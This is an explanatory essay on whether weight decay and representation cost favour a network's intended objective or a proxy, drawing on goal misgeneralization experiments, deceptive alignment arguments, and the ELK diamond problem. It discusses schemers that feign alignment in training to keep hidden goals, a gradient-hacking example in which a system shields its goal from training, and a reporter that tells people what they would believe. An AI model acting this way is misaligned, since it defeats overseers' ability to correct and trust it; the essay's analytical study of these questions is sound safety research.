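# Whether Intended Objectives Have Lower Weight Norm than Proxy Objectives

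## Weight norm and the cost of computing a function

A neural network computes its output by repeated multiplication and addition, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The weights start out random. Training changes them a little at a time until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the outputs the designer specified, and the training loss measures how far off they still are. For any finite set of examples, many functions give the same outputs on the examples but differ on other inputs, so something other than the examples must determine which function the network computes.

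Standard training for modern networks includes a pressure towards small weights, which may influence which of the functions that fit the examples a network learns. Some functions need larger weights than others. The pressure helps the designer if the intended function needs the smallest weights of any that fit the examples, but works against the designer if a rival that fits equally well needs smaller ones. People disagree about which case is more common, and about whether the comparison can tell us anything about the goals of a trained AI system.

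### Weight norm and weight decay

The weight norm measures the overall size of a network's weights. Here it means the sum of their squares, which is strictly the squared Euclidean norm. A network with the three weights 3, −1 and 2 has a weight norm of 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, credits Krogh and Hertz with formalising it in 1991 as a penalty on the squared norm, which has the same effect.

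The equivalence takes one line. Add a penalty $k\sum w^2$ to the training loss $\mathcal{L}$, where $k$ sets the strength. The slope of the penalty with respect to any one weight $w$ is $2kw$, so a step of plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ is

$$w \;\leftarrow\; w - \eta\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} + 2kw\right) \;=\; (1 - 2\eta k)\,w - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}.$$

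The weight shrinks by the factor $1 - 2\eta k$ and then changes by the same gradient step as it would without the penalty. Musat notes that large networks today mostly use a "decoupled" variant, which applies the shrinking separately from the gradient step. With the adaptive optimisers common in such training, this variant is not exactly equivalent to a squared penalty, but most of the theory still uses the penalty.

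### The cheapest weights for a function

The penalty applies to the weights, but the designer cares about the function they compute. Ongie and Parhi (2026) point out in *Representation Costs in Data Science* that different weights can compute the same function, even in a single neuron. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by $w$, replaces a negative result with zero (an operation called ReLU), and multiplies the result by $v$. Multiplying $w$ by any positive number and dividing $v$ by the same number leaves the output unchanged for every input. Infinitely many weight settings therefore compute this function, some of them with enormous norms. The norm of a particular setting may thus reveal very little about the function, and the smallest norm among all the settings that compute it is more informative.

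That smallest norm is the representation cost. Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, writes it as

$$R(f) = \min_{w\,:\,f_w = f} \|w\|^2,$$

the minimum over all weight settings $w$ whose network function $f_w$ equals $f$. If the architecture cannot compute $f$ at all, the cost is infinite.

The definition earns its keep because the training loss depends only on the function. One can therefore minimise loss plus penalty in two stages, first finding the cheapest weights for each function and then choosing among the functions:

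$$\min_w \; \mathcal{L}(f_w) + k\|w\|^2 \;=\; \min_f \; \mathcal{L}(f) + k\,R(f).$$

A penalty on weights is therefore also a penalty on functions, and $R$ gives the size of the penalty for each function. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) describes learning as a search through all functions for one with a small representation cost. This view draws on an older argument, which *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) traces to Bartlett in 1997, that the size of the weights matters more than their number. A modern network has enough weights to fit almost anything, so the number of weights constrains very little.

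The simplest case one can work out by hand has two weights. The network multiplies its input $x$ by $v$ and then by $u$, giving $y = uvx$. To compute $y = ax$ it needs $uv = a$. A square is never negative, so

$$(|u| - |v|)^2 \ge 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad u^2 + v^2 \;\ge\; 2|u||v| \;=\; 2|a|.$$

Equality holds when $|u| = |v| = \sqrt{|a|}$, which the network can attain, so $R = 2|a|$. For $a = 4$, the weights 1 and 4 have a squared norm of 17, while the weights 2 and 2 have the minimum of 8. Jacot gives a general formula for linear networks that reduces to $2|a|$ for two layers with one input and one output.

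The same balancing happens in two-layer networks with ReLU units. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2024) proves that if one first rescales each hidden unit so that its incoming weights and bias have length one, the cost is the smallest achievable sum of the absolute values of the outgoing weights, plus a term for the output bias. (That paper counts half the squared norm, which is why the factor of 2 disappears.)

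However, the minimum squared weight norm needed to compute a function depends on the network's architecture. A network with a single weight computes $y = ax$ with a squared norm of $a^2$. For $a = 4$ that is 16, compared with 8 for a network with two weights; for $a = 0.5$ it is 0.25, compared with 1. Deeper networks have different formulas again, so a claim that a function needs only a small norm is incomplete without the architecture.

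### Comparing classifiers at a fixed margin

Comparing the raw weight norms of two classifiers is meaningless, because the weights can be shrunk without changing any decision. A two-class network outputs a score whose sign determines the class. Dividing both weights of $y = uvx$ by ten divides every score by a hundred but leaves its sign the same. Shrinking the weights further can bring the norm of any such classifier as close to zero as one likes.

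The remedy is to require a minimum margin. The margin on an example is the score times the correct label (+1 or −1), so it is positive when the classifier is right. The margin on a dataset is the smallest margin on any example in it. We can then ask which classifier has the smallest norm among those with a margin of at least 1. Alternatively, we can fix the norm at 1 and ask which classifier has the largest margin.

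Both comparisons have the same winner. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, give a short proof for networks in which multiplying every weight by $c > 0$ multiplies the score by $c^L$. ReLU networks without bias terms behave this way, with $L$ the number of layers. Take weights with norm 1 and margin $\gamma > 0$. After scaling by $c$ the margin is $c^L\gamma$, which reaches 1 when $c = \gamma^{-1/L}$. The squared norm at that point is

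$$c^2 = \gamma^{-2/L}.$$

A larger margin at norm 1 always means a smaller norm at margin 1. For example, suppose the two-weight network is trained on $x = 3$ with label +1 and $x = -3$ with label −1. At norm 1 the product $uv$ can be at most ½, so the best margin is $\gamma = 3/2$. Margin 1 requires $uv = 1/3$, and the smallest squared norm that achieves this is 2/3, which equals $\gamma^{-2/L}$ for $L = 2$. Reaching margin $m$ instead of 1 multiplies the smallest squared norm by $m^{2/L}$ for every classifier of the same depth, so their ranking by norm is the same at any margin.

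Minimising a loss with a weak penalty leads to roughly the same comparison. *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves that when weights minimise the logistic loss (the usual loss for two-class problems) plus a penalty on their norm, their margin approaches the largest possible for that norm as the penalty strength $k$ goes to zero. For a squared penalty, the total is roughly $\exp(-\|w\|^L\gamma) + k\|w\|^2$. The first term shrinks as the margin grows, and the second grows with the norm. The theorem assumes the same scaling property and a network able to classify every training example correctly. It applies to the weights that minimise the total, which training may not reach.

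### "Reach the coin" and "go right"

The intended function is the input-output behaviour the designer wants on all inputs, including those not seen in training. A proxy is a different function or goal that fits the training data about as well.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so an agent that simply went right earned the same reward as one that aimed for the coin. When they placed the coin at random, the trained agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level. It still handled the obstacles well, so the researchers call the failure goal misgeneralization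 rather than incompetence.

Success rates alone can mislead here, because an agent that heads right will hit many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a script choosing at random among rightward moves got it in 55.50%. "Go right" also seems to describe the agent's behavior better than "go to the end wall". When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent passed through it and kept going in all 114 cases where it got that far. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) adds a check from other training runs by scoring trained policies on a proxy reward not used to train them. The policies were capable enough to pursue the proxy on levels where it differed from the true goal.

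None of these experiments measured a weight norm. Langosco and colleagues remark that going right appears easier for the agent to learn, and suggest that proxies in general may use features that are simpler or favoured by the network's inductive biases. That is compatible with "go right" having a lower representation cost, but an agent could also learn it first for reasons unrelated to norm. The coin result establishes that an agent can learn a proxy instead of the intended objective, but not why.

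In Jacot's definition, the cost also depends on the set of inputs on which the network has to match the function. If that set contains only the training levels, two policies that act identically on them are the same function and have the same cost. Their costs can differ only if the set includes levels with the coin somewhere else. The agent never encounters those levels in training, but its final weights still determine how it behaves there, and a norm penalty would favour whichever extension of the training behaviour has the lower cost. Nobody seems to know which extension that is.

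### When the norm decides

Suppose the network could compute either the intended function or the proxy, and write $\mathcal{L}$ for the training loss of each (for an agent, the shortfall in reward). With penalty strength $k$, the proxy has the lower total when $\mathcal{L}_{\text{proxy}} + kR_{\text{proxy}}$ is less than $\mathcal{L}_{\text{intended}} + kR_{\text{intended}}$. Rearranged:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{proxy}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{intended}} \;<\; k\,\bigl(R_{\text{intended}} - R_{\text{proxy}}\bigr).$$

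The left side is the proxy's extra training loss, and the right side is what it saves on the penalty. As a made-up example, suppose the penalty is $k$ times 5,000 for the intended function and $k$ times 4,800 for the proxy, with $k$ equal to 0.0001. The proxy then saves 0.02, so its total loss, including the penalty, is lower only if its extra training loss is below 0.02. If the intended function has the smaller penalty, the right side is negative, and the proxy can have the lower total loss only by fitting the training data better than the intended function does, which can happen when the labels or rewards contain mistakes.

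The norm therefore decides only when the losses are close. In the original coin levels they are almost equal, so on this account even a small difference in norm would be enough. Moving the coin in some of the levels widens the gap between the losses. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent go for it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to make the agent seek them anywhere. Varying the position helped less in a maze version, where the agent had to find cheese that at first always lay in the top right corner. The agent kept heading for the corner even after the researchers let the cheese appear across a fair-sized region around it.

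All of this fits the inequality, with the maze proxy giving the larger reduction in weight norm. It fits other explanations equally well, since any training method that responds to lost reward will drop a proxy once the proxy loses enough reward.

The inequality also assumes an all-or-nothing choice, but a network can combine the options. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) analyses networks with several circuits, which are parts that each compute their own answer and agree on the training data. The paper proves that the best allocation gives more weight to circuits with lower norm and, under some conditions, gives every circuit some weight.

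Splitting a job between two circuits can lower the total squared weight norm, depending on how each circuit's squared norm grows with its contribution. Suppose the circuits use separate weights and would have squared norms of 1 and 2 if each did the whole job. If squared norm grows in proportion to contribution, as in the two-weight network, the total is lowest when the first circuit does everything. If it grows with the square of the contribution, as with a single weight, giving the first circuit two-thirds of the job and the second one-third brings the total to 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3, less than either circuit alone. In that case, a network might compute some of each function when their norms differ only modestly. The example doesn't establish whether ordinary training gets near the lowest total.

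The comparison so far has been between functions. A goal is instead a claim about why a system behaves as it does, and two systems with different goals can behave identically. Representation cost is a property of the behaviour, so using it to rank goals requires a further argument.

One view is that proxies require a lower weight norm than the intended objective, so weight decay makes misaligned goals more likely. The opposite view is that the intended objective requires the lower weight norm, so weight decay favors it. A third view is that weight norm can rank functions but not goals.

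## The case that proxies are cheaper

People who argue that proxies are simpler than the intended objective mostly measure simplicity by program length, the bits needed to pick one goal out of many, or the number of weights a goal takes up, rather than by weight norm. But a function that is simple to describe can still have a large weight norm. In the two-weight network, "multiply by a million" is shorter to describe than "multiply by 0.7391846", but its representation cost is 2,000,000 rather than about 1.5. An argument that a proxy is simple must therefore also connect that simplicity to weight norm before it applies to weight decay.

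### How much it takes to specify human values

The oldest version of the case is about human values in general. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines a device that brings about any outcome its user specifies. A man whose mother is inside a burning building asks it to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each added condition still allows some other terrible outcome, because he also cares about her health, her state of mind, the family dog and much else. Yudkowsky grants that a message of finite length could describe all of a person's judgments, but "just because this complexity is finite does not make it small", and he concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." His later essay *Value is Fragile*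 claims that a future shaped by goals not inherited in detail from human morals would contain almost nothing of worth.

*Complexity of value*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, argues that human values consist of many facts that no simple rule generates, and that attempts to compress them into one principle fail. It separately argues that these values are fragile, so a specification that is nearly right can lose nearly all of the value. If 1,000 bytes define a worthwhile life, a system with 950 of them might achieve 0% of the value instead of 95%, perhaps because the missing bytes required someone to consciously experience that life.

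The evidence offered for this is informal. Arbital cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, which includes life, health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. These don't seem to reduce to one another, which is decent evidence that human values have no one-line definition. Arbital also points out that most 1,000-byte strings can't be described much more briefly, but this is weaker evidence because human values aren't a random draw from all possible strings.

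Training can produce a proxy because the training examples may not settle every detail of the intended objective. Suppose they leave 50 of the 1,000 bytes open. Many completions then have the same training loss, and a training method that favours short descriptions will complete the objective with something short, which is unlikely to be what the designer intended.

However, Arbital restricts the thesis to goals that someone writes directly into a system, which excludes systems that learn what people want by observing them. Yudkowsky likewise added a note in 2024 saying that his essay concerns what a superintelligence would have to want, not what it could understand or predict. A very capable system would probably need a detailed model of human values anyway to predict people. The intended objective would then require only the extra weight norm needed to make the system act on that model,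 which may be small. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, draws the opposite conclusion about which goals need little weight norm.

### Three ways to behave well in training

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) tries to make the comparison for systems that already understand what the designer wants. He assumes that training is varied enough to require this understanding. In CoinRun, for example, the designer would keep moving the coin until "go right" stopped working. He argues that even then, systems with quite different goals could all behave perfectly in training.

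An internally aligned system has the designer's objective built in and pursues it for its own sake. A corrigibly aligned system instead has a pointer, a part of the network that directs its behaviour towards what the designer wants, using knowledge of this already represented elsewhere in the network. A deceptively aligned system, or schemer, has some unrelated long-term goal and does what the designer wants during training so that it can pursue that goal later.

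Since their behaviour in training is identical, something else has to decide which one training produces. Hubinger considers a scenario in which the route training takes matters a great deal, and another in which training reliably ends at the simplest solution. For the second scenario he divides each system's complexity into parts:

$$\text{complexity} \;\approx\; \text{world model} + \text{planning procedure} + \text{objective}.$$

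All of the systems need to understand the world and plan equally well, so he treats the first two terms as equal and compares the objectives. The internally aligned system has to specify the designer's whole aim, while the corrigibly aligned system has to specify only what to point at. Even this can be tricky. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother, but may end up following a person. Similarly, "whatever this person says" and "whatever is written on this computer" may usually agree but differ in an important case.

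A schemer can have any long-term goal, including the simplest one available. It uses its existing world model to work out the designer's aim as it goes along. A more complicated aim therefore makes internally and corrigibly aligned models more complex, but not schemers. Hubinger concludes that the schemer is the simplest of the three when the aim is complicated enough. He is less worried about systems trained only to predict text, because prediction may be a very simple objective.

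By simplicity he means the length of the code needed to write down the system's algorithm. He comes closest to weight norm when he cites experiments by Mingard and colleagues, who compared gradient descent with drawing random weights from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution until the network fits the data. The two methods produced particular functions with fairly similar probabilities. A Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ does favour small weights, since

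$$\log p(w) = -\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

But a function's total probability also depends on how many weight settings compute it. A function can be likely under randomly drawn weights without having the lowest weight norm, so these experiments don't show that a shorter code length implies a lower norm.

Hubinger accepts that the schemer has to reason more than the others before each action. He doesn't count this as complexity because the reasoning happens in the activations, the temporary values a network computes for each input, not in the weights. That seems right if the schemer can reuse planning machinery it needs anyway. If it needs extra weights to decide when to pretend, both the schemer's code length and its norm could go up.

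A preference for fast computation would disfavor the schemer, but Hubinger expects designers to move away from it. He points to language models trained on a translation task, where those just large enough to fit the training data did worst on new data. He leaves open how large the schemer's advantage is. If it is 10 bits, a modest change to training might overcome it, but if it is 10,000 bits, overcoming it might require fundamentally different training.

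### What the difference might be worth

In *Simplicity arguments*, part of a longer report on scheming, Carlsmith tries to quantify simplicity. He prefers counting parameters to measuring code length, because code length depends on the programming language and because a network that uses fewer parameters for one job has more left for others. He also warns that calling a system "simple" merely because one thinks it likely would make the argument circular.

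He starts with the cost of representing a concept such as honesty. Suppose a network has a trillion parameters, devotes at most 1% of them to concepts this complex, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. The average cost per concept is then at most

$$\frac{10^{12} \times 0.01}{10^4} = 10^6 \text{ parameters}.$$

A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would save 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the network. Carlsmith considers even this estimate generous.

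The schemer also needs the concept of honesty to pretend to be honest, though, so it can save parameters only in pointing to its goal. Carlsmith supposes that the network has $2^{50}$ concepts that could serve as goals, so 50 bits are enough to give each one its own label. At one parameter per bit, and if the intended goal has a pointer of roughly average length, pointing to it takes at most about 50 parameters more than pointing to the simplest alternative, or one twenty-billionth of a network with a trillion parameters.

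The pointers may not differ in length, because an instruction like "go for that" may be equally short whatever "that" refers to. Carlsmith suggests that the argument could still work if the concepts sit in a numbered database, where lower numbers take fewer bits. The intended goal might be number 12,634. A schemer can use any suitable goal, so if there is one among the first hundred, its pointer is shorter. But this depends on a picture of how networks store goals that Carlsmith himself doesn't trust very far.

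He has another doubt, which I find more telling in the form of his example than as a general worry about simplicity.

If training selected strongly for simple goals by any available route, it should produce schemers with extremely simple goals unrelated to their training. A system trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen. Carlsmith is sceptical of that prediction. Even if concepts that matter in training become simpler to aim at, the intended goal matters in training too, so it would get the same benefit. Overall, he thinks schemers can probably have simpler goals, but that the difference may be very small.

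How much fifty parameters add to the squared norm depends on their size. If each has size 0.01, together they add 0.005, and if each has size 1, they add 50. At a penalty strength of 0.0001, the proxy's penalty would be lower by 0.0000005 in the first case and 0.005 in the second. Other influences on the training run could easily outweigh the smaller difference.

### Weight decay once a goal has formed

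Weight decay acts at every training step, so it might also change a goal that a system already has. If a simpler version of the goal gives the same training loss, shrinking the weights should push the network towards it. If so, a schemer should expect its goal to drift. Even a perfectly aligned system would drift towards a simple proxy, unless it noticed the danger in time and helped its designers freeze the relevant weights.

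The intuition that proxies have lower weight norm comes partly from grokking, in which a network memorises the answers to its training problems and only much later learns a general method. Neel Nanda found a "cleanup" stage in one such network, where weight decay removed the memorised answers once the general method was working. So weight decay can remove parts of a network that are no longer needed, but in this case it kept the general method, which is hardly an example of a proxy having lower weight norm.

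The argument requires the proxy to have a lower weight norm, not just a simpler description. It also requires a gradual path to the proxy through weight space, along which the loss never rises faster than the penalty falls. Training would counter some of this drift, because an aligned system acts directly on its goal. Damage to the goal therefore changes the system's behaviour, and training corrects any change that reduces reward. The drift could continue only in situations that training doesn't test.

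A schemer's goal is less protected from simplification. The schemer behaves well in training whatever its goal is, so, as Hubinger notes, the only updates that still affect the goal come from regularisation, such as weight decay. Carlsmith points out that if the schemer can foresee that training will simplify its goal, it has less reason to scheme for it.

### Translating or simulating

Comparing goals requires guessing how a network stores them. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, from the Alignment Research Center, poses a problem in which one can compare two functions instead.

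A network called the predictor forecasts what security cameras will show after a sequence of actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that a diamond still appeared to be in place after a thief had taken it. The predictor might represent the theft internally even though its predicted video looks normal. A second network, the reporter, takes the predictor's internal state as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond safe?" People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to judge.

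The designer wants a direct translator, which finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and expresses it in human terms. The proxy is a human simulator, which extracts the predicted video, works out what a person would believe after watching it, and gives that as the answer. Both are right on every training question that people answer correctly. If the diamond is gone but the cameras still show it, and the question is whether the diamond is there, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

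Whether the simulator or the translator is simpler depends on the predictor. The simulator needs a model of how people understand the world, a way to reason with that model and a way to extract the video. Those requirements depend mainly on the people and needn't grow with the predictor. The translator has to match the predictor's concepts to human ones. This may be easy for a small predictor, making the translator simpler, but very hard for a huge predictor with unfamiliar concepts.

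Suppose, for illustration, that the translator is a thousandth as complex as the predictor and the simulator has a complexity of one million units. The translator is then simpler than the simulator until the predictor's complexity passes one billion units. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the problem as especially hard when the two sets of concepts are severely mismatched and the human model is simpler than the predictor's. The translator's complexity may have some limit, since it only has to interpret knowledge that the predictor actually uses, but that limit would rise as the predictor used more knowledge.

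The simulator has a separate advantage when the people labelling the answers make mistakes. It reproduces those mistakes, while the translator gives the correct answer and is penalized for it. Training could therefore favour the simulator even if it had the higher weight norm.

ARC's *ELK prize results* explains why checking whether a reporter is useful for predicting people could fail to catch simulators. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, then simulating one in a disguised form is also simpler and faster than translating, and the disguised simulator can be of little use for predicting people. This argument works only if the disguise adds less complexity and computation than simulating saves over translating.

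All of these comparisons are of complexity or computing time rather than weight norm. But the translator and the simulator are both functions from the predictor's state to an answer, so each has a representation cost in a given architecture. Nobody seems to have calculated either one.

### When a less accurate solution wins

A proxy might also be favored even if it fits the training data slightly worse than the intended objective. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues for this using singular learning theory, which describes the Bayesian posterior for models such as neural networks, meaning the probability assigned to different weights after $n$ training examples.

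Take one region of weights around a simple, misaligned solution and another around a complex, aligned one. Let $\ell$ be the average training loss of each. Let $\lambda$ be its local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that is lower when the loss stays low across a broad region. Leaving out smaller terms, the log probability of a region is $-(n\ell + \lambda\log n)$ plus a constant common to both. The misaligned solution is therefore more probable when

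$$\ell_{\text{misaligned}} - \ell_{\text{aligned}} \;<\; \frac{\log n}{n}\,\bigl(\lambda_{\text{aligned}} - \lambda_{\text{misaligned}}\bigr).$$

This has the same form as the inequality for weight decay, with $\log n / n$ in place of the penalty strength and $\lambda$ in place of the representation cost. As the number of examples $n$ grows, $\log n / n$ shrinks, so the more accurate solution is eventually favored. If the misaligned solution has a loss 0.01 higher and a $\lambda$ 10 lower, it is favored until $n$ reaches roughly 9,100.

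The coefficient $\lambda$ is not a norm. The calculation can start from a Gaussian prior that makes large weights less probable, but if that Gaussian is fixed, its effect doesn't grow with $n$, so breadth affects the comparison far more than the size of the weights does.

The formula also doesn't establish that the aligned solution is the more complex one. To support that claim, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues return to the intricacy of human values. They argue that even if a designer supplied a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, these would probably leave room for shortcuts that comply in most cases and use fewer effective parameters. This is plausible, but they don't measure it.

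Ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference either. The paper cites an experiment by Carroll and colleagues on transformers (the architecture behind most language models) that learned to solve regression problems. Training first approached a solution with a lower estimated coefficient and then moved to one with a higher coefficient, which is consistent with the theory. However, the simpler, lower-coefficient solution generalised, while the more complex one memorised. The experiment supports the idea that training can favour simplicity for a while, but here the simpler solution was presumably the one a designer would want.

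### Agents that learned the proxy

The proxy that the CoinRun agent learned looks simpler than the intended objective, since "get the coin, then go to the end" adds a condition to "go to the end."

Rohin Shah and colleagues found something similar in Monster Gridworld, a simple simulation in which an agent collects apples for points and shields for protection against monsters. Monsters were usually present during the short training episodes, so shields were roughly as important as apples. In longer episodes, the agent kept collecting far more shields than it needed, even after all the monsters were gone. "Collect apples and shields" is a simpler rule than "collect apples, and collect shields while there are monsters".

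In the Tree Gridworld, the agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. It first learned a simple behaviour, chopping regardless of how many trees remained. With further training it learned to chop only when there were more than six, which was more complicated but earned more reward.

Like the CoinRun researchers, Shah and colleagues didn't measure weight norms. The order of learning in Tree Gridworld might depend on which behaviour gradient descent can improve fastest from a random start, and the extra reward is an obvious explanation for the later change.

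Simple goals might also be easier to find because more weight settings produce them. In a network with three weights, a goal that fixes one weight leaves a plane of possible settings, while a goal that fixes two leaves only a line, so a random search is more likely to come near the plane. But the goal that is easier to find can have the larger norm. If the first goal requires a weight of 5 and the second requires two weights of 0, their smallest squared norms are 25 and 0.

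A more direct test would be to train one agent only to reach coins and another only to go right, on levels where these goals require different behavior. If both agents had the same architecture and performed equally well, researchers could compare the smallest weight norms found for each.

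## The case that the intended objective is cheaper

Ngo's argument starts with a schemer whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A goal of making staples would lead to the same behaviour in training, so if the staple goal can be represented with a lower weight norm, weight decay should slowly turn the paperclip goal into the staple goal.

Ngo then goes a step further. The schemer's reasoning runs

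$$\text{misaligned goal} \;\to\; \text{"I should get high reward"} \;\to\; \text{good behaviour}.$$

If training removed the misaligned goal and made high reward a goal in its own right, the system would behave the same way, and the weights that stored the old goal would be free for other uses. A system that starts as a schemer might therefore become aligned if it had to pretend to be aligned for long enough. Ngo remarks that this sometimes happens to people.

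Deleting the hidden goal leaves a desire for reward, though, which matches the intended objective only if the reward is right in every case. Ngo accepts this, and says that with flawed rewards his argument predicts a reward-maximising system instead of an aligned one. He also considers a schemer whose middle step is "I should behave in aligned ways". Deleting that schemer's hidden goal would leave something much closer to what the designer wanted, but the middle step adds some complexity wherever behaving well and getting high reward require different actions. A schemer could also have both drives, and then the outcome would depend on how it reconciled them.

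### Whether the hidden goal costs anything extra

The reduction in weight norm is smaller than the diagram suggests. Any system with a misaligned goal and the ability to plan can work out that it should get high reward. It derives this middle step each time it plans, rather than storing it in its weights. Making high reward the goal would take new weights, possibly with as large a norm as the old goal's, so replacing the old goal reduces the norm only by the difference between the two.

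The reward function may also be complicated. Storing a second copy of it as a goal would then add too much weight norm, so the network would need a pointer to a representation it already has. This works if the weights already contain one, but not if the network works out what earns reward as it runs. Even a stored representation will probably contain errors. A schemer that corrects them as it runs would earn more reward than a system that takes the flawed representation as its goal, so the training loss would favour the schemer regardless of weight norm.

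One commenter found the drift from paperclips to staples "totally non-obvious" and "probably false". Ngo replied that he expects the weights to move towards the simpler of two systems that perform equally well. With a norm penalty, he is right about the minimum only if "simpler" means "lower norm", and a shorter chain of steps doesn't always have a lower norm.

A toy network shows how this can fail. Suppose good behaviour needs a signal of strength $a$. A direct weight $d$ supplies part of it, and a chain of two weights supplies the remaining $a - d$. As in the two-weight network, the chain costs at least twice the strength it carries, so the smallest total is

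$$d^2 + 2(a - d) \;=\; (d-1)^2 + 2a - 1.$$

For $a = 1$, the chain alone has a squared norm of 2 and the direct weight alone has 1. The norm falls steadily as the direct weight takes over the signal, so weight decay would remove the chain, as Ngo expects. For $a = 4$, the chain alone has a squared norm of 8 and the direct weight alone has 16. The minimum is 7, reached when the chain carries three quarters of the signal. Two multiplications are only a loose analogy for a chain of reasoning, but they show that an extra step can lower the norm.

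A schemer may not need high reward. In many forms of reinforcement learning, a component called the critic predicts the reward, and training strengthens actions that do better than the prediction. An agent that likes seeing dogs might keep that preference just by seeing about as many dogs as the critic predicts. Its middle step would be something like "do as well as usual", and deleting the goal behind that step wouldn't leave an aligned system. Ngo answers that a critic in a separate network would most likely rate merely matching the prediction as the worse action, so training would discourage it. He is much less sure what happens when the agent and the critic share a network.

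Ngo also appeals to running time. Over a million training episodes, the schemer would begin each one by recalling its goal and concluding that it should pretend, then act exactly as an aligned system would. He expects even a small penalty on description length to add up over that many updates. He also expects networks to be biased against the wasted computation, because they could use it for something else. Weight decay doesn't create this second bias, because a weight adds the same amount to the norm however often the network uses it. The wasted computation matters only if it leaves too little for the task and so raises the training loss.

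Ngo allows two exceptions. One is gradient hacking, in which a system arranges its own computations so that training doesn't change its goal. Suppose a system stores its goal as the text "eat apples", which has ten characters. Wherever it needs a number $n$, it multiplies $n$ by the length of the goal and divides by ten. Changing the goal to "eat pears" would make all of those numbers 10% too small and ruin the system's performance, so weight decay couldn't gradually move it to the simpler goal. The other exception is a modular architecture, which Ngo thinks may explain why people who pretend to hold a value don't reliably come to hold it.

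The argument that weight decay would push even an aligned system towards a simple proxy has the same premise as Ngo's argument, that weight decay simplifies a goal wherever the loss allows it. The conclusions are opposite because the first argument depends on some proxy being simpler than the intended objective, whereas Ngo assumes that caring about the reward directly is simpler than having any hidden goal. If a hidden goal is the simplest, weight decay stops changing the system's goal once it reaches that one, and from then on pretending does preserve it.

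### Pointing at a concept the network already has

A network trained to predict large amounts of text already represents a great many human concepts, and it pays for those whatever its goal is. Write $R_0$ for the smallest norm that gives it this knowledge, and $R_c$ for the smallest norm that gives it the same knowledge and also makes it act on concept $c$. The cost of having $c$ as a goal is then

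$$R_c - R_0.$$

The complexity of human values is mostly in $R_0$, so it no longer counts against the intended objective.

Carlsmith doubted that a pointer to a complicated concept takes more parameters than a pointer to a simple one. In the simplest case, the pointer's norm also has little to do with the concept's complexity. Suppose an activation of strength $s$ indicates that a concept is present, and a single weight $p$ has to turn this into a motivating signal of strength 1. Then $p = 1/s$, and the pointer adds $1/s^2$ to the squared norm. A pointer to a complicated concept with $s = 2$ adds 0.25, while a pointer to a simple one with $s = 0.5$ adds 4. A real pointer would surely involve more than one weight.

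But the network can point to any concept it already has, including paperclips, staples, reward and the approval of whoever is watching. If all pointers add about the same weight norm, weight decay doesn't favor any of them. If the norms vary, weight decay favors the intended concept only if its pointer adds less than the pointer to every rival that fits the training data, and almost any long-term goal fits if the model is a schemer.

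A pointer can also be slightly wrong. If the aim is to protect swans and the pointer picks out only white swans, the system loses reward only when a black swan appears. Moving the pointer to the right concept might barely increase the weight norm, but training puts little pressure on the system to make that change until the designer adds more black swans to the training data.

The pointer argument is a good answer to the claim that human values are too complicated to be a low-norm goal. It doesn't show that they are the lowest-norm goal, and Carlsmith's estimate that the differences between goals are tiny suggests that something other than the norm may determine which goal a model learns.

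### Which goal forms first

The answer could instead depend on the order in which a system acquires its abilities. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, considers a language model that learns from a large body of text and is then trained with human feedback to follow directions within ethical limits. By the time feedback begins, the model already understands what it means to follow directions and has a fair idea of the ethical limits, but it doesn't yet have goals about the world. It is then easy for training to point the model's goals at concepts it already has, and there's no reason to build a separate proxy.

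Wheaton thinks this works even if the model's understanding is flawed. If its goal is its own mistaken idea of what the designer wants, it has no other goal to hide. Whenever the mistake lowers the reward, training corrects the idea and the goal together. But a model whose goal is paperclips can keep learning what the designer wants without adopting that as its goal.

He also doubts that gradient descent would produce the long-term goals that scheming requires. Scheming is worthwhile only if the model cares enough about what happens after training and knows that it is in training. A slightly longer-term goal alone doesn't make pretending worthwhile, and it competes with pursuing immediate reward, so gradient descent should push the model away from it.

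The reply most relevant to weight norm is that long-term goals may be simpler. "Care about apples" is shorter than "care about apples in this episode but not in others". If the restriction takes extra weights, weight decay would push towards removing it, against the slope that Wheaton describes. Nobody has the numbers to compare these two pressures.

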